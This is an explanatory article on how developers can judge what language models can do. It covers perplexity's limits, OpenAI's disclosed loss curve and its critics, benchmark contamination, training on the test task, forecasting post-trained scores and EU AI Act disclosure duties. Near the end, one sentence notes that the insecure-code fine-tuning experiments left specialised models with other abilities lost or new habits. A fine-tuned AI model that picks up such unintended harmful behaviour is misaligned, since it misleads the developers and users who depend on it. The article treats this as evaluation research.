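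- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress outside pre-training. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss.

It is hard to judge how large an improvement is without knowing the lowest achievable loss. Reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove almost half of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.6, but only about a quarter if it were 0.3.

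The figures come from OpenAI's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026) describes this code as a fixed snapshot that the company kept out of training. One advantage of private code is that the models are unlikely to have memorised it. But the figures measure how well the models predict one company's programs, and outsiders can't check them without permission. Pachocki himself notes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on.

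### What the critics found in the curve

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, supports publishing the figures but doubts that they measure progress well on their own. OpenAI's graph shows that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the products improved greatly. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3.

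The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser split the same text into 10 per cent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the text equally well would have an 11 per cent higher average loss per token, so 0.91 would become 1.01. Such a change could hide real progress. Mowshowitz also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact in the curve's shape. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, though he notes that there is little held-out data.

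Microsoft has since reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on the same code, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokeniser. That is close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. For companies that use other tokenisers, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, because the byte count does not depend on the tokeniser. Taylor and McCoy propose another correction for tokeniser differences in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*.

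Choosing the model with the lowest perplexity also does not always select the most accurate one, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves mathematically. Suppose model A always gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and each wrong answer a lower one, so its top choice is always right. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions out of ten and 0.1 on the tenth, where it gives a wrong answer a higher probability. The average loss is 0.92 for A and 0.24 for B, so B has the lower perplexity, but A is right every time and B only 90 per cent of the time. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026) reports the same objection from researchers at Google DeepMind.

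The complaint that loss is a poor indicator of usefulness predates these figures. In a LessWrong discussion of whether emergent abilities are a mirage, a commenter quotes the remark that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text.

OpenAI's training data also changed over the several years its series covers, whereas the link between equal loss and equal ability was found for models trained on the same data. Within one company's models from one period, a sharp fall in loss is probably a good reason to test for new abilities. Lower loss is much weaker evidence for ranking models from different years or companies.

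### When training resembles the test

Benchmark scores measure something closer to what developers need, but a model can recall the answers if the test questions appear in its training data. This is called contamination, and the best way to detect it is to search the data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and questions with the same meaning. An outside developer can't do this without the training data.

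A model can also gain from practice on the same kind of question without having seen any of the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to report adding instructions and question-and-answer formats to pre-training. They then fitted

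accuracy = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × newer + chance level

*C* is the pre-training compute, and *c* is the point at which scores start to rise above chance. "Newer" is 1 for the later models and 0 for the rest, so θ is the later models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers next fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point. When they fine-tuned only some of the older models on this data, they reproduced gaps of about the original size.

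The format of the questions explained most of the difference on MMLU. In the usual version, the prompt lists four options and the model picks a letter. In the "cloze" version, the prompt contains only the question, and the researchers check which of the four answers the model rates as the most probable continuation. The newer models' advantage almost disappeared in the cloze version. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally use the cloze format and showed almost no gap, but rewriting them as multiple choice produced a gap of 11 to 12 points. The newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions but had not necessarily gained more knowledge.

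The same practice also lowered the amount of compute at which the ability appeared to emerge. Without it, the older models began to score above chance on MMLU at about 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰. A straight line against the logarithm of compute then explained 95 per cent of the variation in scores, up from 63 per cent. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy had not removed the jump. At least some "emergent" knowledge was therefore already present in smaller models that could not yet handle the question format.

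This matters a great deal to developers comparing base models, because Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia before the adjustment, but all three followed much the same trend afterwards. Olmo 3's gains in mathematics during mid-training may be partly due to practice of this kind.

*Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) finds that models score higher on a benchmark when its word frequencies more closely match those of their pre-training corpus. A high score on a test written in ordinary web English may therefore overstate how well a model will handle a developer's documents if they are full of unusual terms.

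### Forecasting the finished product

Since most developers use post-trained models, forecasting what those models can do may be more useful. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only 2 per cent of post-trained models exceed, and fitted an S-shaped curve to these scores.

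At 10²⁴ operations, roughly the compute used in the first training stage of the larger Olmo 3 model, the curve gives scores of 83 per cent for following instructions, 56 for academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and 54 for hard mathematics. These are scores for the best models, and a typical model with the same compute does worse.

The researchers tested the curves by fitting them to models from one period and applying them to models released in the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. Mathematics was the main exception, because new models kept scoring above the old limit. By the end of the period, the estimated limit for models with 13 billion weights was 94 per cent in mathematics but 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Later training seems to make up for a small base model much more easily in mathematics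 than in knowledge.

The upper limit for post-trained models rose steadily with compute, but a base model with more compute often scored lower than one with less. Base models were already near that limit on knowledge tests but far below it in mathematics and following instructions. Differences in how much test-like material each developer puts into pre-training would explain much of the irregularity among base models, since post-training gives almost every model some practice with such material. The comparison also favors post-trained models, because their limit is estimated from many versions of each base model, which smooths out the bad ones, while a base model has only one score.

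Compute explains less than you would think from the smooth curves. The S-shaped curve missed the intended share by an average of 2.2 percentage points across tasks and periods, and a single fixed limit that ignores compute missed it by 3.6.

Partway through post-training, developers often want to predict how well a model will do after a long run of reinforcement learning, before they pay for it. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) found that the score after supervised fine-tuning can mislead them. Training on the same worked solutions up to eight times raised that score, but after reinforcement learning the model did worse than one that had trained on them twice. Training on the shortest solutions had a similar effect.

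They compared three ways to predict the final result in mathematics: the ordinary single-attempt score, pass@64 and the loss on worked solutions held out from fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the final result, where 1 means the prediction put the models in exactly the right order.

| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | Single attempt | pass@64 | Held-out loss |
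|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and repetition | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Amount of data and repetition | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.94 | – |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | 0.98 | – |

Pass@64 works because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on. The held-out loss rises when a model has begun to memorise its examples, but it can't be used to compare models fine-tuned on different kinds of examples, so the last two rows have no entry.

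The correlations come from models that had already been fine-tuned, so they don't show that a base model's pass@64 predicts results after reinforcement learning equally well. Kang and colleagues tested only mathematics and one type of reinforcement learning. They also left Qwen3 out of the main comparison, because its results after reinforcement learning were nearly the same however it was fine-tuned.

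### What makers have to tell developers

Developers can run few of these forecasts themselves, so they depend on what the model's maker discloses. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build these models into their own systems enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties.

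An annex to the Act lists the minimum information that providers must supply, including the tasks the model is meant for, its architecture and number of weights, its permitted uses, the maximum length of inputs and the technical requirements for integrating it. Providers must also describe the training data "where applicable", including its type, its source and how they selected it. They may protect trade secrets, and the duty generally doesn't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk.

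Under the EU AI Act, providers keep evaluation results in documents for the AI Office and national authorities. The minimum information they must give developers does not include these results, separate scores from before and after post-training, or a search of the training data for test questions. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content, but developers can't determine from the names of the main datasets and most-used websites whether a particular skill came from them.

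Voluntary disclosure has got worse by one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, scores large developers out of 100 on what they publish. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the questions and the list of companies. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. *What Carries Forward?* found similar gaps in model documentation.

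### Abilities found after release

Even full disclosure would leave some abilities unknown, because makers sometimes don't know what their models can do. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to questions for a GPT-3 model that OpenAI was already selling access to. Its accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on one set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K. The weights were the same, so anyone who had tested the model with only the plain questions would have badly underestimated it.

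In September 2023, soon after OpenAI released the text-completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, users discovered that it played chess well if they gave it the moves in the notation of published games. Mathieu Acher estimated its strength at about 1,750 Elo, the level of a good club player, although it sometimes made illegal moves. OpenAI's chat models played much worse. A few months later, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper on another subject, revealed that GPT-4's pre-training data included games by players rated 1,800 or higher. It is a reasonable guess that the smaller model learned from the same games, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

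In both cases the model had the ability at release, but no one had yet found the right prompt. A developer who relies on a model being unable to do something, for instance in a safety argument, should expect similar discoveries.

### Checks that don't need the corpus

Developers can run the following checks with only the model's answers, except where the table notes otherwise.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
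|---|---|---|
| Unpublished test questions from the real task | Whether the model can do this work now | Performance on cases the developer didn't think of |
| Familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same problem | Dependence on common wording, names or numbers | Which documents the model learned from |
| Worked examples and several prompts | Whether a failure came from the way of asking | Whether a still better prompt exists |
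| Many attempts at each problem | Whether good answers occur at all | Abilities rarer than the number of attempts can detect |
| The same fine-tuning for every candidate (needs weights or a fine-tuning service) | Which model is the better starting point | Which stage of training gave it the advantage |
| Loss per byte on private text (needs token probabilities) | How well the model predicts the developer's kind of material | Whether it can use that material correctly |
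| Scores on tests published before and after the model's release | Signs of contamination | Small amounts of it |

The fewer questions a test has, the less precisely it measures a model's ability. If a model gets 80 per cent of 50 questions right, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. With 200 questions it is still about 5.5 points, so a three-point difference between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

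It is also easy to read too much into zero successes. If a model fails 64 independent attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. By the same calculation, a model that gives no harmful answers in a thousand tests could still give them at a rate of 0.3 per cent, or 300 in 100,000 requests.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested for contamination using only public scores. The AIME 2025 competition took place in February 2025, so only models released later could have had its questions in their training data. The researchers used each model's score on an older test, MATH-500, to predict its AIME 2025 score, and checked whether the later models did better than predicted. Among 90 models with comparable MATH-500 scores, the later ones did slightly better, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about 15 per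 cent of the time. The researchers found no clear sign of contamination but could not rule out a modest amount. Their method also compares groups of models, so it can't show whether the particular model a developer wants to use is contaminated.

The fine-tuning check is the most informative for a developer who plans to adapt a model anyway. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that scores before adaptation may not predict scores afterwards, and that the practice data need to resemble only the type of task, not the test itself. The check takes little compute compared with pre-training. But a specialised model can lose other abilities or pick up new habits, as the experiments with insecure code showed. The developer therefore has to repeat the behavioural tests on the version that users will get, and again whenever the maker replaces the underlying model.
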